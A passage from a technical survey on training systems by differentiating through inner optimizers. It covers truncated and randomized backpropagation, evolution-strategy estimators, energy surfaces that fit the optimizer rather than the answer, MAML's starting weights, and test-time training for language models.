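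This guarantee requires the objective to curve upwards along the whole path. If it does so only around the last n candidates, the bound contains the factor 2^{K−n+1}, because each skipped step might double the effect of an earlier change. With 50 steps and 10 differentiated, the factor is over two trillion, so the bound is too loose to be useful. The group's experiments on Omniglot are consistent with the theory. The error fell exponentially with n when the inner objective included a penalty for moving away from learned weights, like iMAML's, but not when they removed it.

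Shaban and colleagues also proved that differentiating a single step can be enough for training to reach an exact stationary point of the outer loss, provided the inner run is long and its steps are small. The outer problem must also be free of sampling noise, and the learned parameters must be able to push each step in any direction. Any direct effect these parameters have on the outer loss must not strongly oppose their effect through the inner steps. In a two-variable example, the group added a term to the outer loss that pulled the learned parameters directly towards a fixed point. One-step truncation then converged to the wrong solution, and differentiating more steps quickly reduced the error.

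Their results on real data were better than the proofs suggest. In one experiment, they learned a weight for each of 5,000 digit images, half of which had wrong labels. The inner run took 100 steps. Differentiating one of them gave a test accuracy of 87.5%, five gave 88.1% and all 100 gave 88.3%. The truncated versions did not converge to a stationary point of the outer loss, but the remaining error hardly affected accuracy.

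On Omniglot, the group also compared truncation with a short horizon:

| Inner steps run | Steps differentiated | Outer updates | Accuracy | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 95.8% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 5,000 | 96.3% | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 5,000 | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 15,000 | 97.8% | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1 | 15,000 | 97.7% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 15,000 | 96.6% | 0.1 |

With one differentiated step, running 50 steps was about one point more accurate than running one. But running one step took only a quarter of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which is better for the same amount of time. Truncation with 15,000 updates was about two points more accurate than full unrolling with 5,000 and took less time in total.

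At a converged solution, differentiating n steps amounts to taking the first n terms of the series for −H⁻¹M. The conjugate gradient method approximates the same quantity faster. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, then by the convergence rates that Shaban and colleagues give, differentiating 50 steps reduces the error factor only to about 0.61, while 50 conjugate gradient iterations reduce it to about 0.005. However, truncation also works when the inner run has not converged.

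### Leaving out early steps on purpose

As the previous section showed, leaving early steps out of the backward pass can improve the gradient for a system that runs to convergence, but not for one that stops after a fixed number of steps. Scieur and colleagues showed how long the derivative's error can grow before it starts to shrink. On quadratics, with the step size at which gradient descent converges fastest in the worst case, the error can grow for about as many steps as the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Its peak can exceed the initial error by a factor of the same order. With a condition number of 1,000, the error could therefore still be growing at the end of a 50-step unroll. In a simplified case, they show that their error bound never rises if the step size is below about 1.41 divided by the largest curvature. Gradient descent itself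 converges with step sizes up to 2 divided by that curvature.

Leaving steps out of the backward pass also frees time for more forward steps. In an example from Mehmood and colleagues, differentiating a step takes three times as long as running it, so a program that runs and differentiates 500 steps could instead run 800 and differentiate the last 400 in the same time. They tested this exchange on least-squares problems. On the problems that converged most slowly, with the step size that converged fastest, the best gradient came from removing 80% of the differentiated steps, the largest cut they tried. With a much smaller step size, the cut did not help because the derivative hardly got worse even without it.

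### When truncated gradients point the wrong way

Long training runs often have no single endpoint that matters, so the outer loss averages the inner loss over the whole run. Programs then commonly cut the run into windows, differentiate each window separately and add up the gradients. Each gradient includes the effect of a window's steps on the loss within that window but omits their effect on the loss in later windows.

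In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) tested this by tuning the learning rate of Adam, a standard optimizer, for a small digit classifier trained for 10,000 inner steps. The learning rate started close to its best value. With short windows, training lowered it away from that value, and the outer loss rose. The sum of the truncated gradients tended to point in the opposite direction to the true gradient. Windows of 1,000 steps or more reduced the bias and led to a lower outer loss.

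These results are compatible with those of Shaban's group, who measured the outer loss once, at the end of a run, and proved small errors only for suitably bowl-shaped objectives. Metz and colleagues averaged the loss over a run on a neural network, where an early step can affect thousands of later losses. A somewhat longer window may not help. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) saw no reason to expect the bias to fall steadily as the window grows, because the inner dynamics are so complex. One can check a truncated gradient by computing the full gradient on a small sample and measuring the angle between the two. When Shaban's group did this, the cosine between the one-step and full gradients was always positive on Omniglot but sometimes negative on a problem built from CIFAR-100 images.

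Full unrolling removes the truncation bias, but its gradients can explode. If the landscape has curvature −1 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by 1.1. The effect is 117 times as large after 50 steps and almost 14,000 times as large after 100.

Metz's group also showed how the outer loss itself becomes hard to optimize. They ran gradient descent with momentum on (w − 4)(w − 3)w², which has two valleys, starting from w = −1.2. With low momentum, w settled in the nearer valley at 0. With more momentum it reached the deeper valley near 3.5, and with still more it swung between the two before settling in one. When they ran only a few steps, the final loss changed smoothly with the momentum setting. When they ran many, the final loss nearly jumped at the settings where w switched valleys, and the gradient there was enormous. Such a gradient is correct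 for a very small change in momentum but is a poor guide to the effect of a larger one.

The same thing can happen when training changes the loss landscape or the starting point, since either can determine which valley the optimizer reaches. Differentiating through fewer steps limits the size of the gradient but does not remove the jumps in the outer loss.

### Warm starts

A warm start begins each inner run where the previous one ended, instead of at a fixed or learned starting point. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as an implicit form of truncation, because a run that begins near the solution skips most of the early steps that would make the derivative less accurate. The programmer does not have to choose how many steps to leave out.

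Warm starts also change what training learns. When every outer update runs five steps from 0, training puts the quadratic's minimum at b = 2.442. If each run instead continues from the last result, y gets closer to b with each outer update, and training settles only when both equal 1, the right answer. But a trained system that then starts at 0 and takes five steps would return 0.410. Training with warm starts therefore suits a system that will also start near its solution when used, or one that will run until it converges.

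*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) continues the inner run in this way to tune learning rates, momentum and weight decay within a single training run. The method updates these settings after every ten batches and looks back over five steps. To avoid storing old weights, it evaluates all five steps at the current weights. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato acknowledge the risk of short-horizon bias but report better results from varied initial settings, with runs taking two to three times as long as ordinary training.

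Carrying the inner state over makes it depend on past values of the learned parameters as well as current ones. On an energy with two valleys, a candidate can remain in the valley where an earlier version of the energy put it, even though a fresh start on the final energy would lead to the other. Vicol, Kolter and Swersky (2023), in *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single*, call this dependence hysteresis. They say it affects any method that updates the outer parameters during an inner run, and its impact varies by problem. A developer can look for it by freezing the trained parameters and rerunning the optimizer from fresh starts.

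### Estimators that avoid truncation bias

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient without a backward pass. The program adds a random perturbation ε to the learned parameters θ, runs the inner optimizer, subtracts the same perturbation, runs it again and compares the outer losses:

$$g=\frac{\epsilon\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta-\epsilon)\big]}{2\sigma^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of each entry of ε. The average of g over many perturbations is the gradient of a smoothed outer loss, which blurs the near-jumps that Metz's group found. But each estimate needs complete inner runs, so updates to θ are slow.

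Running evolution strategies on one window at a time gives faster updates but brings back the truncation bias. An earlier method, Persistent Evolution Strategies, removes the bias by carrying each perturbed copy's inner state from one window to the next. It multiplies the loss in each window by the sum of all the perturbations the copy has received so far, which accounts for the effect of earlier perturbations on later losses. However, its variance can grow with the number of windows, and Vicol and colleagues report that it works poorly beyond roughly 100 windows.

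Vicol and colleagues' own method, ES-Single, gives each copy one perturbation and keeps it for the whole run. They compared its variance with that of the persistent method on a small recurrent network that processed 1,000 characters of text. The variance of ES-Single stayed the same however many windows they used. The persistent method had slightly lower variance than ES-Single with 10 to 100 windows, but substantially higher variance with many more. They also prove that ES-Single is unbiased when the outer loss is quadratic in the learned parameters. On other losses, it estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss, which can differ from the true gradient.

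The variance still grows with the number of learned parameters, P. In the quadratic case, the estimate from one pair of runs has a total variance of P + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. For an energy network with a million weights, the variance is about a million times the squared length, and doubling the number of pairs only halves it. The method is therefore much better suited to tuning a few settings than to training a whole energy network.

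Metz's group estimated the gradient with both evolution strategies and backpropagation through the same perturbed runs, then combined the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The variance of the backpropagated estimate was about five orders of magnitude smaller than that of the evolution strategies estimate at the beginning of training, but about twenty orders of magnitude larger later. Combining the estimates let them train an optimizer with about 1,000 parameters on inner runs of 10,000 steps. The optimizer was faster than tuned hand-designed optimizers on the task it was trained for.

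Randomized truncation runs the backward pass for a random number of steps. The program divides each step's contribution by the probability of reaching that step, which makes the estimate correct on average. In a long run on the quadratic, the true derivative for b is 1. If the program continues backwards with probability 0.9 after each step, it differentiates ten steps on average, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.95. A fixed cut at ten steps always gives 0.65, so removing the bias adds a lot of noise. For the variance to stay finite in an unlimited run, the probability of continuing must be above 0.81. If the landscape curves downwards all along the path, no probability below 1 keeps the variance bounded as the run gets longer. Randomized truncation works best on bowls, where the error of a fixed cut is already easy to control.

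In reinforcement learning, inner updates change an agent's behaviour and therefore the data it collects for later updates. Vuorio's group studied a correction that gives credit for this effect. With truncated gradients, the correction did not always reduce the bias, but it led training to better solutions. It also increased the variance, which at some point exceeded that of evolution strategies. The group found none of the estimators good enough to train complex sets of learned parameters over long horizons.

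### What truncation does to the learned landscape

Truncation limits how many steps ahead training rewards the network for steering the optimizer, but truncation alone does not put the minimum at the right answer.

The straight-line energy can be written as E(y) = −sy, where s is learned. After ten steps of size 0.1 from 0, the candidate equals s. Its derivative with respect to s is 1 through all ten steps and 0.1 through the last step alone. If the right answer is 3, both versions of the outer-loss gradient are zero only at s = 3. Both methods therefore learn the same straight line, which has no minimum, but training with the last-step gradient takes longer. The early steps still affect the tenth candidate, and the outer loss depends only on that candidate. Local supervision differs from shortening the backward pass because it gives every step its own target.

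The same holds for the quadratic with a fixed start at 0, where training on 50 steps puts the minimum at 1.005 whether the program differentiates all 50 steps or only the last.

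## Failure one: an energy surface that fits the optimizer and not the answer

Ten optimizer steps on the straight-line energy −3y gave the right answer, even though that energy has no minimum. That example was made by hand, but Amos and Yarats showed that ordinary neural network training can produce the same defect. They used the x·sin(x) task from the first section, with x between 0 and 2π, where the right answers run from about −4.81 to 1.82. After training, the optimizer's answers were accurate but not necessarily minima of the energy.

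### What the outer loss leaves open

The optimizer starts at y = 0, so the tenth candidate is the sum of its ten steps:

$$y_{10}=-0.1\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{\partial E}{\partial y}(x,y_k)$$

The optimizer's output after ten steps is minus the average slope of the energy at the ten candidates where it takes a step. For each x, the outer loss therefore constrains only this average and leaves the rest of the surface free. For instance, the energy E(x, y) = −y·x·sin(x) is a straight line in y for every x, yet its outer loss is zero. At x = 2, where the right answer is 1.82, the optimizer returns 0.91 after five steps, 1.82 after ten and 3.64 after 20.

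Amos and Yarats plotted the trained network's energy and found the same kind of surface, though a more complicated one. The optimizer could move downhill from 0 to the right answer even if the answer was not a minimum. When they ran the trained system for a different number of steps than in training, its predictions quickly became poor.

*NOVAS* (Exarchos, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and remarked that the result looks more like ordinary regression than energy-based prediction. The straight-line energy fits that description, because the network computes x·sin(x) in the usual way and stores it as a slope, and the ten steps only copy it into y.

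### Optimizers that need a valley

Amos and Yarats also trained an energy through a version of the cross-entropy method (CEM), the sampling-based planner from the first section. Ordinary CEM selects the best candidates, and a tiny change in the energy usually doesn't change which ones it selects, so training gets no useful gradient through that choice. Their version, DCEM, replaces the choice with smooth weights. They ran it for ten iterations of 100 candidates each, with weights that added up to ten.

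DCEM reached the same training loss as unrolled gradient descent, but the energy surface it produced had local minima around the right answers. Amos and Yarats explain that DCEM samples the surface more globally and has to narrow its search to a minimum.

The arithmetic of CEM suggests a further reason. If ordinary CEM draws a large sample from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keeps the best tenth, then on a straight line that slopes down to the right the mean moves to 1.75 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.41. Later iterations repeat this on a smaller scale, and the mean ends near 2.98. The steepness of the line makes no difference, because CEM uses only the ranking of the candidates. Any energy that falls steadily in the same direction gives the same answer, so training can't encode the answer in the steepness. For CEM to return 1 for one input and −4 for another,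 the energy has to change direction somewhere in the region that the sampler visits, and a valley at the right answer is a simple way to do that.

A straight line would still work if the right answer were 2.98. Amos and Yarats warn that DCEM can also overfit to its own settings, in less obvious ways. They mention that other tricks, such as using several starting points or a random number of steps, could make gradient descent end at a minimum.

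The sampler in *NOVAS* is similar but is differentiable without modification. It draws candidates from a Gaussian, rescales their energies to lie between 0 and 1, and moves the mean towards the candidates with lower energy. Exarchos and colleagues trained one network by differentiating through all ten iterations and another by differentiating through only the last, with a stop-gradient on the rest. Both networks learned an energy surface with the right shape and still predicted well when the number of iterations changed at test time. Differentiating through only the last iteration made training about five times as fast as with DCEM.

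The change of optimizer is a more likely cause of the better surface than the shorter backward pass. The fully unrolled version learned the better surface too, and the previous section showed that gradient descent can still learn a straight line with a shorter backward pass.

### A loss that determines the surface

A different approach is to keep the optimizer and change the outer loss. Sodhi, Dexheimer and colleagues (2021), in *LEO*, wanted to train energies for robots that work out their own position, or the position of an object they are pushing, from sensor readings. Some of the best optimizers for this problem are not differentiable, so unrolling was not an option. Their method uses the optimizer to find answers with low energy, and then updates the weights by

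$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x_i,\hat y_{i,s})\Big]$$

Here yᵢ is the right answer for example i, the ŷ are S sampled answers with low energy, and γ is the learning rate. The first gradient lowers the energy of the right answer, and the second raises the energy of the samples. This kind of rule is called contrastive. It treats the samples as constants, so no gradient passes through the optimizer.

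The rule comes from treating the energy as a description of a probability distribution, in which an answer y has a probability proportional to exp(−E(x, y)). The loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability:

$$L=E_\theta(x,y)+\log\int e^{-E_\theta(x,y')}\,dy'$$

The integral runs over every possible answer, so a low energy anywhere makes the loss worse. If the samples come from this distribution, the update follows the gradient of L. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, L is lowest when the distribution matches that of the right answers. This determines the energy for each x up to an added constant, which does not move the minimum. L does not depend on the step count, the step size or the starting point, whereas all three affect the squared error of the tenth candidate.

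For the energy ½(y − b)², the contrastive rule changes b by −γ times the average sample minus the right answer. Samples from the energy's distribution have an average of b, so training stops when b equals the right answer. But if each sample is what gradient descent returns after five steps of size 0.1 from 0, the average is only 0.41b, and training stops when b is 2.442 times the right answer, just as it did with unrolling. The rule therefore corrects the surface only if the samples depend on the surface and not on where the optimizer started or how long it ran.

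Sodhi and colleagues meet this condition approximately. They run the Gauss–Newton method, which minimizes a sum of squares by repeatedly solving a linear approximation to the problem, until it reaches a solution. They then draw samples from a bell curve centred there. The curvature and a temperature setting, which they found critical, determine how widely the samples spread. On a navigation problem with 900 variables, a sampler without the bell-curve approximation gave similar training results but took about a hundred times as long. However, a bell curve around one solution won't usually produce samples in a distant second valley, so the rule can't directly raise the energy there unless the optimizer sometimes ends in that valley.

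In an appendix, they tested the rule on x·sin(x) against two unrolled systems, one using gradient descent and the other Gauss–Newton. They trained each system twice, starting the optimizer once at y = 0 and once at the right answer. The second start is possible only in training, but it shows how much the starting point affects the surface. An optimizer that starts at the right answer only has to stay there, and gradient descent will stay there on any surface with zero slope at that point, even one that is flat or has a peak there.

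All the systems reached a low final loss. When the unrolled systems started from 0, their energies had several minima, some away from the right answers. Their surfaces changed when they started from the right answer instead. The contrastive rule produced a similar surface from both starting points, with a single valley along x·sin(x).

One of the unrolled systems used the same Gauss–Newton method as LEO, so the choice of optimizer alone can't explain the difference. But the evidence is a set of plotted surfaces for one simple function. On the robot tasks, the paper compared LEO with black-box parameter search and a recurrent network, so we don't know whether LEO would predict more accurately than an unrolled system there.

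### Realistic images from an unrealistic energy

The same problem appears on a larger scale in energy-based models that generate images. These models learn an energy that should be low for realistic images and high for all others. To generate an image, a program usually starts from random pixels and runs Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with noise added at every step:

$$y_{k+1}=y_k-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla E(y_k)+\varepsilon\,n_k$$

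Here nₖ is random noise and ε sets the size of both the step and the noise. If the process runs for long enough with a small ε, it produces images with roughly the probabilities that the energy assigns to them. Training uses a contrastive rule of the same form as LEO's, which lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones, without differentiating through the sampler.

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found that models trained this way could generate realistic images in about 100 steps. When they let the sampler run much longer, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, and their energy fell well below that of real images. They report the same defect in every earlier model of this kind they examined.

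Their explanation closely resembles the straight-line energy. If the noise is low and the sampler always starts from random pixels, training adjusts the slope until

$$K\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,v\approx R$$

where K is the number of steps, v is the average size of the energy's gradient along the path, and R is the average distance from a random starting image to a real one. The sampler follows a nearly straight path and stops when it has covered that distance. Training with more steps doesn't bring it closer to a true sample, because the slope shrinks in proportion.

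Measurements in a companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), fit this formula. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with different numbers of steps. The image score in the table is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

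| Steps K | Average gradient size | K × gradient size | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 38.9 | 213.1 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 38.5 | 182.5 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44.0 | 92.1 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 48.5 | 68.3 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 48.8 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

The number of steps rises twentyfold, but the number of steps multiplied by the gradient size rises by only about a quarter. More steps also improved the images, although the comparison is imperfect because the group added less noise to the training images at longer horizons.

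These models show that an energy surface can fit its optimizer instead of the answer even without unrolling, when training sends no gradient through the optimizer's steps. Comparing the right answers with outputs that still depend on the starting point and the number of steps is enough to cause this failure.

Nijkamp and colleagues also trained what they describe as the first models of their type with realistic long-run samples. They kept 10,000 generated images in memory and continued the sampler from these for 500 steps per update. Starting from random pixels would have taken about 20,000 steps per update. They also tuned the noise. With too little, training from stored images tended to make the energy flat, because the sampler could easily find images with lower energy than the real ones. With enough noise, the slope had to be strong enough to hold the images in realistic regions.

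A follow-up, *A Neural Network MCMC sampler that maximizes Proposal Entropy* (2020), reduced the computation by replacing Langevin dynamics with a sampler whose moves come from a trained network. Each update of the energy took about as much computation as 280 Langevin steps, compared with 500 in the earlier work. The paper reports stable training and shows images after 100,000 further sampling steps. Those runs started from stored images, so they test whether realistic images stay realistic, but not whether the sampler can reach them from random pixels.

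### When a fitted surface is good enough

The best reply to these objections is that many users need only the answers. Belanger and colleagues recognized that an optimizer run for only a few steps may not be minimizing the energy at all, but thought this acceptable if the predictions are accurate. They did find it important to use the same optimizer settings, including the number of steps, in training and at test time.

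Their results support the reply. On the noisy depth images, systems unrolled for three steps did slightly better than similar systems unrolled for 20, which often oversmoothed the images. Belanger's group suggest that a short unrolled network may be easier to train, and that stopping early may favour plausible images. An ordinary feed-forward network with a similar design reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 37.0, against 40.4 for their best energy-based system. So the few descent steps seem to have helped, even though nothing guaranteed that they ended at a minimum.

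Making the energy easier to optimize can also reduce accuracy. When the group restricted the energy to be convex in the answer, which rules out separate valleys, the score for labelling the roles of phrases fell slightly, from 80.7 to 80.3, and they couldn't get reasonable results on the depth images. Convexity alone would not have put the minimum in the right place, since the quadratic trained for five steps was also convex.

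Nijkamp and colleagues go further and throw the energy away after training, keeping only the short run of the sampler. They call this short run a wrong sampler of a wrong model, but argue that it is a valid model in its own right. When training settles, the contrastive update is zero on average, so each quantity ∂E/∂θ has the same average over the generated images as over the real ones. If training changes only the last layer of the energy network, these quantities are the network's image features. On a set of celebrity faces, their image score was 23.0 (lower is better), against 32.7 for DCGAN, a well-known image generator of the time. Because the sampler had not converged, its output still depended on the starting pixels, so they could blend two images smoothly by blending their starts, which would not work with a fully converged sampler.

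This defence applies only if the system always runs with the settings it was trained for and the energy is used just to guide the optimizer. The image models gave oversaturated images a lower energy than real photographs, so their energy would be a poor measure of realism. Users also can't expect a better answer from running the optimizer for longer.

Combining energies is also risky, although Belanger's group list it among the advantages of energy-based models. Suppose two systems have each learned the energy −3y, so each returns 3 after ten steps of size 0.1. Their sum is −6y, and the same ten steps return 6, which neither system would return alone. If each energy instead had its minimum at 3, the sum would have its minimum there too.

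## Failure two: starting weights that decide where adaptation ends

In the previous section, training distorted the inner objective. In few-shot learners such as MAML, the inner objective is an ordinary loss, and training sets only the starting weights. On a simple quadratic, a learned starting point can keep the result away from the minimum for a few steps, but its influence fades as the optimizer continues. A neural network's loss can have many minima, so the starting weights can matter much more.

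### What MAML rewards

With one inner step of size α from the starting weights θ, MAML's outer loss is

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{few}}(\theta)\big)$$

where L_few is the loss on a task's few examples and L_new is the loss on other examples from the same task. The loss of θ before the step does not appear in the sum. The starting weights may do badly on every task, provided that the step repairs them. If the step is small,

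$$L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{few}}(\theta)\big)\approx L_{\text{new}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{few}}(\theta)$$

Training can therefore lower the outer loss by finding weights that already do well, or weights where the two gradients are large and point the same way, so that a step on the few examples also helps on the other examples. Finn and colleagues described MAML both as learning features that suit many tasks and as making the loss on each new task highly sensitive to the weights.

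A model with two weights shows how sensitivity helps. Its prediction is s·w, and the right answer y is 1 on half of the tasks and −1 on the other half, so no fixed prediction suits them all. The weights start at s = 3.162 and w = 0, the loss is ½(sw − y)², and the step size is 0.1. The first prediction is therefore 0. One gradient step leaves s unchanged and moves w to 0.3162y, so the new prediction is y on every task. With a start at s = 1 and w = 0, the first prediction would also be 0, but the same step would move it only to 0.1y.

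### One gradient step can compute almost anything

MAML learns only the starting weights, whereas a recurrent network that reads the training examples as input can learn any way of using them. Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that MAML is still no more limited in principle.

Their theorem starts with one training example (x, y) and a test input x\*. For any continuous function of x, y and x\* over a bounded range of values, there is a deep network with suitable starting weights whose output at x\*, after one gradient step on (x, y), is as close to that function as desired. With several training examples, the same holds for any continuous function that ignores their order.

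The theorem requires a sufficiently deep network with an extra learned input that starts at zero and changes with the other weights in the gradient step. The derivation assumes a small step size, so that terms in α² and higher powers drop out. The label must also be recoverable from the gradient of the loss. This is true of squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but not of absolute error, whose gradient gives only the sign of the error. For several examples with continuous labels and a squared-error loss, no two examples may have the same input.

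Finn and Levine proved the theorem by constructing such a network. A gradient step on one example changes each weight matrix only by the product of an error vector and an activation vector, which is a matrix of rank one and can store little. They therefore placed N linear layers in a row, between a network that extracts features and a network that produces the output. Together, the N small changes can alter the combined linear map by a matrix of rank N. After the step, the test input sends the following signal to the output network:

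$$z=-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,e(y)\,k_i(x,x^*)$$

Here e(y) is an error vector that contains the label, the starting weights determine the matrices A_i, and the number k_i depends on the training input and the test input. In the simplest version of the proof, each k_i is nonzero only when the pair (x, x\*) falls in one small range. The matrices A_i encode which range that is, so z identifies both inputs and the label. The output network then works like a lookup table with arbitrary entries.

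The output network must also behave differently before and after the step. Before the step, z is zero, and the network behaves as a linear function that predicts 0 and passes the label back to the earlier layers through the gradient. After the step, z is nonzero, which switches on the lookup table.

A single weight is enough to imitate this switch. Suppose a network's output is g(w), where g(w) = w if w is within 0.01 of zero and g(w) = −10w if w is more than 0.02 from zero, with a smooth join between them. The weight starts at 0, the label is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The slope of the loss at w = 0 is −1, so a step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.1. The output changes from 0 to −1, and the inner loss rises from 0.5 to 2. The optimizer moved w in the direction that lowers the loss near the start. But the step in effect wrote the label into w, and the shape of g beyond 0.02 determines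 how the network's output depends on it.

Finn and Levine note that their construction works even when the gradient points in the wrong direction, so the description "adapts by gradient descent on squared error" rules out very little about what a system computes. It rules out answers that depend on the order of the examples, if the optimizer uses them all in one step, but not a system that learns the opposite of its labels.

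The theorem only proves that such starting weights exist. Whether training finds them depends on the outer loss, the tasks and the choice of gradient descent. In the paper's experiments, MAML and two recurrent learners did about equally well on tasks similar to the training tasks. MAML did better than the recurrent learners on distorted characters and on sine curves with larger amplitudes than those in training.

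Another of their experiments shows that the starting weights can still matter after many steps. They trained MAML with five inner steps on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and then ran the optimizer for up to 100 steps on 20 examples. The MAML network and a randomly initialized one reached about the same accuracy on those examples. On new examples, the randomly initialized network did very badly, while the MAML network's accuracy did not fall. Gradient descent fitted both networks to the same data, so the difference on new examples came from their starting weights.

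### Fast learning or features that were already there

MAML may succeed because its networks change a great deal in a few steps, or because they hardly need to change. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) tested these explanations on the small networks then used in few-shot research. They separated the last layer, which assigns features to classes, from the layers that compute the features. The last layer normally has to adapt, because the first output may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next.

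They then removed more and more of the adaptation. The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, where each task has five classes.

| Training | What adapts to a new task | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All layers | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| MAML | Last layer only | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Through updates to the last layer only | Last layer only | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Through updates to the last layer only | Nothing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
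| Ordinary classification | Nothing | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| None (random weights) | Nothing | 32.9% | 43.2% |

In the rows where nothing adapts, the program discards the last layer. It compares a new image's features with those of the labelled examples and gives the most weight to the labels of the most similar examples.

Freezing every layer except the last lowered MAML's accuracy by at most about two points. The features stayed nearly the same during adaptation, with a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this was already true a third of the way through training. Adapting only the last layer, in both training and testing, gave almost the same accuracy as MAML and was about four times as fast on a new task.

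The inner steps still helped during training. Features trained through the updates scored about eight points higher than those from ordinary classification, even though neither system adapted at test time. Training through an optimizer can thus produce weights that work without it at test time. In such a system, the starting weights determine nearly all of the result because the optimizer changes them very little.

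Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied standard benchmarks, where new tasks resemble the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, which freezes the last layer in the inner loop and so forces the features to change. BOIL did better than both MAML and the last-layer version when the new tasks came from a different domain. The finding is therefore that feature reuse was enough for those benchmarks, which doesn't contradict the theorem about what starting weights could do.

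### A language model that trains as it reads

Tandon and colleagues call their method for language models that keep training as they read TTT-E2E, short for end-to-end test-time training. Let ℓ_t(W) be the error of weights W in predicting token t. Ordinary pretraining minimizes the average error of one fixed set of weights over a text of T tokens:

$$L_{\text{naive}}(W_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_0)$$

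TTT-E2E instead measures each error with the weights that the model will have when it reaches that token:

$$L(W_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1}),\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

The inner objective and the outer loss use the same measure of error, so they are less likely to conflict than in the examples above. But training also adjusts the starting weights according to how each update affects every later token.

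These are the two losses behind the toy comparison in the first section, where weights trained on L_naive gained little from the updates and weights trained on L gained a lot. Ordinarily trained weights can gain more in a normal language model than they did there. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which updating all the weights of an ordinarily trained Transformer as it read Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.3 to 16.4. In another experiment it cites, a model that read 512 tokens at a time and kept learning matched one that could see 2,048 tokens and did not learn. Training through the updates improves on the baseline of updating ordinarily trained weights.

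The full version of TTT-E2E keeps an attention window of about 8,000 tokens and updates its weights about every 1,000 tokens. The updates change only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the last quarter of the network. MLPs are the layers that process each token separately. Updating the attention layers as well made the outer training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed at test time, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

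For the main comparison, Tandon's group trained 3-billion-parameter models on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E had lower error than full attention by about the same margin at every context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed text 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

In a 24-layer model, updating only the last layer, or three layers, did not keep up with full attention on long texts. Updating six did, and updating twelve was hardly better. The updated layers have to store what the model has read, which is a larger job than matching five outputs to five classes.

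As with the few-shot networks, some of the improvement nevertheless came from how training through the updates had shaped the starting weights. In the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, TTT-E2E already had a lower error than full attention, although at that point the two models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon's group suggest that ordinary weights must be good at predicting every part of a text, whereas TTT-E2E's need to be good only until the next update. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it separately.

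This early advantage is not automatic. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to reprocess each completed stretch of text and refine their stored memory of it. The models do this with extra forward passes instead of gradient steps, and training backpropagates through all of those passes. On unfamiliar code, a model that processed each stretch four times matched an ordinary model with 2.39 times less context. But in the first stretch, before any refinement, its error was higher than the ordinary model's.

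TTT-E2E is much worse than full attention at finding a specific string in a long text. In 128,000 tokens of text, full attention found the string in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of string, while TTT-E2E found it in 3% to 6%, about the same as its attention window achieves without updates. The updates store what helps predict the rest of the text, so they don't store an irrelevant string. Training is also slow, taking 3.4 times as long as with full attention at the 8,000-token length used for most of pretraining.

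Later papers have changed the inner problem or the optimizer. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) also learns from the prompt, but avoids sending full next-token gradients through every adapted layer because of the computing resources required. *GradLev* (2026) describes updates after every token. Training can learn coefficients of its update rule as well as the starting weights, so the optimizer is not completely fixed.

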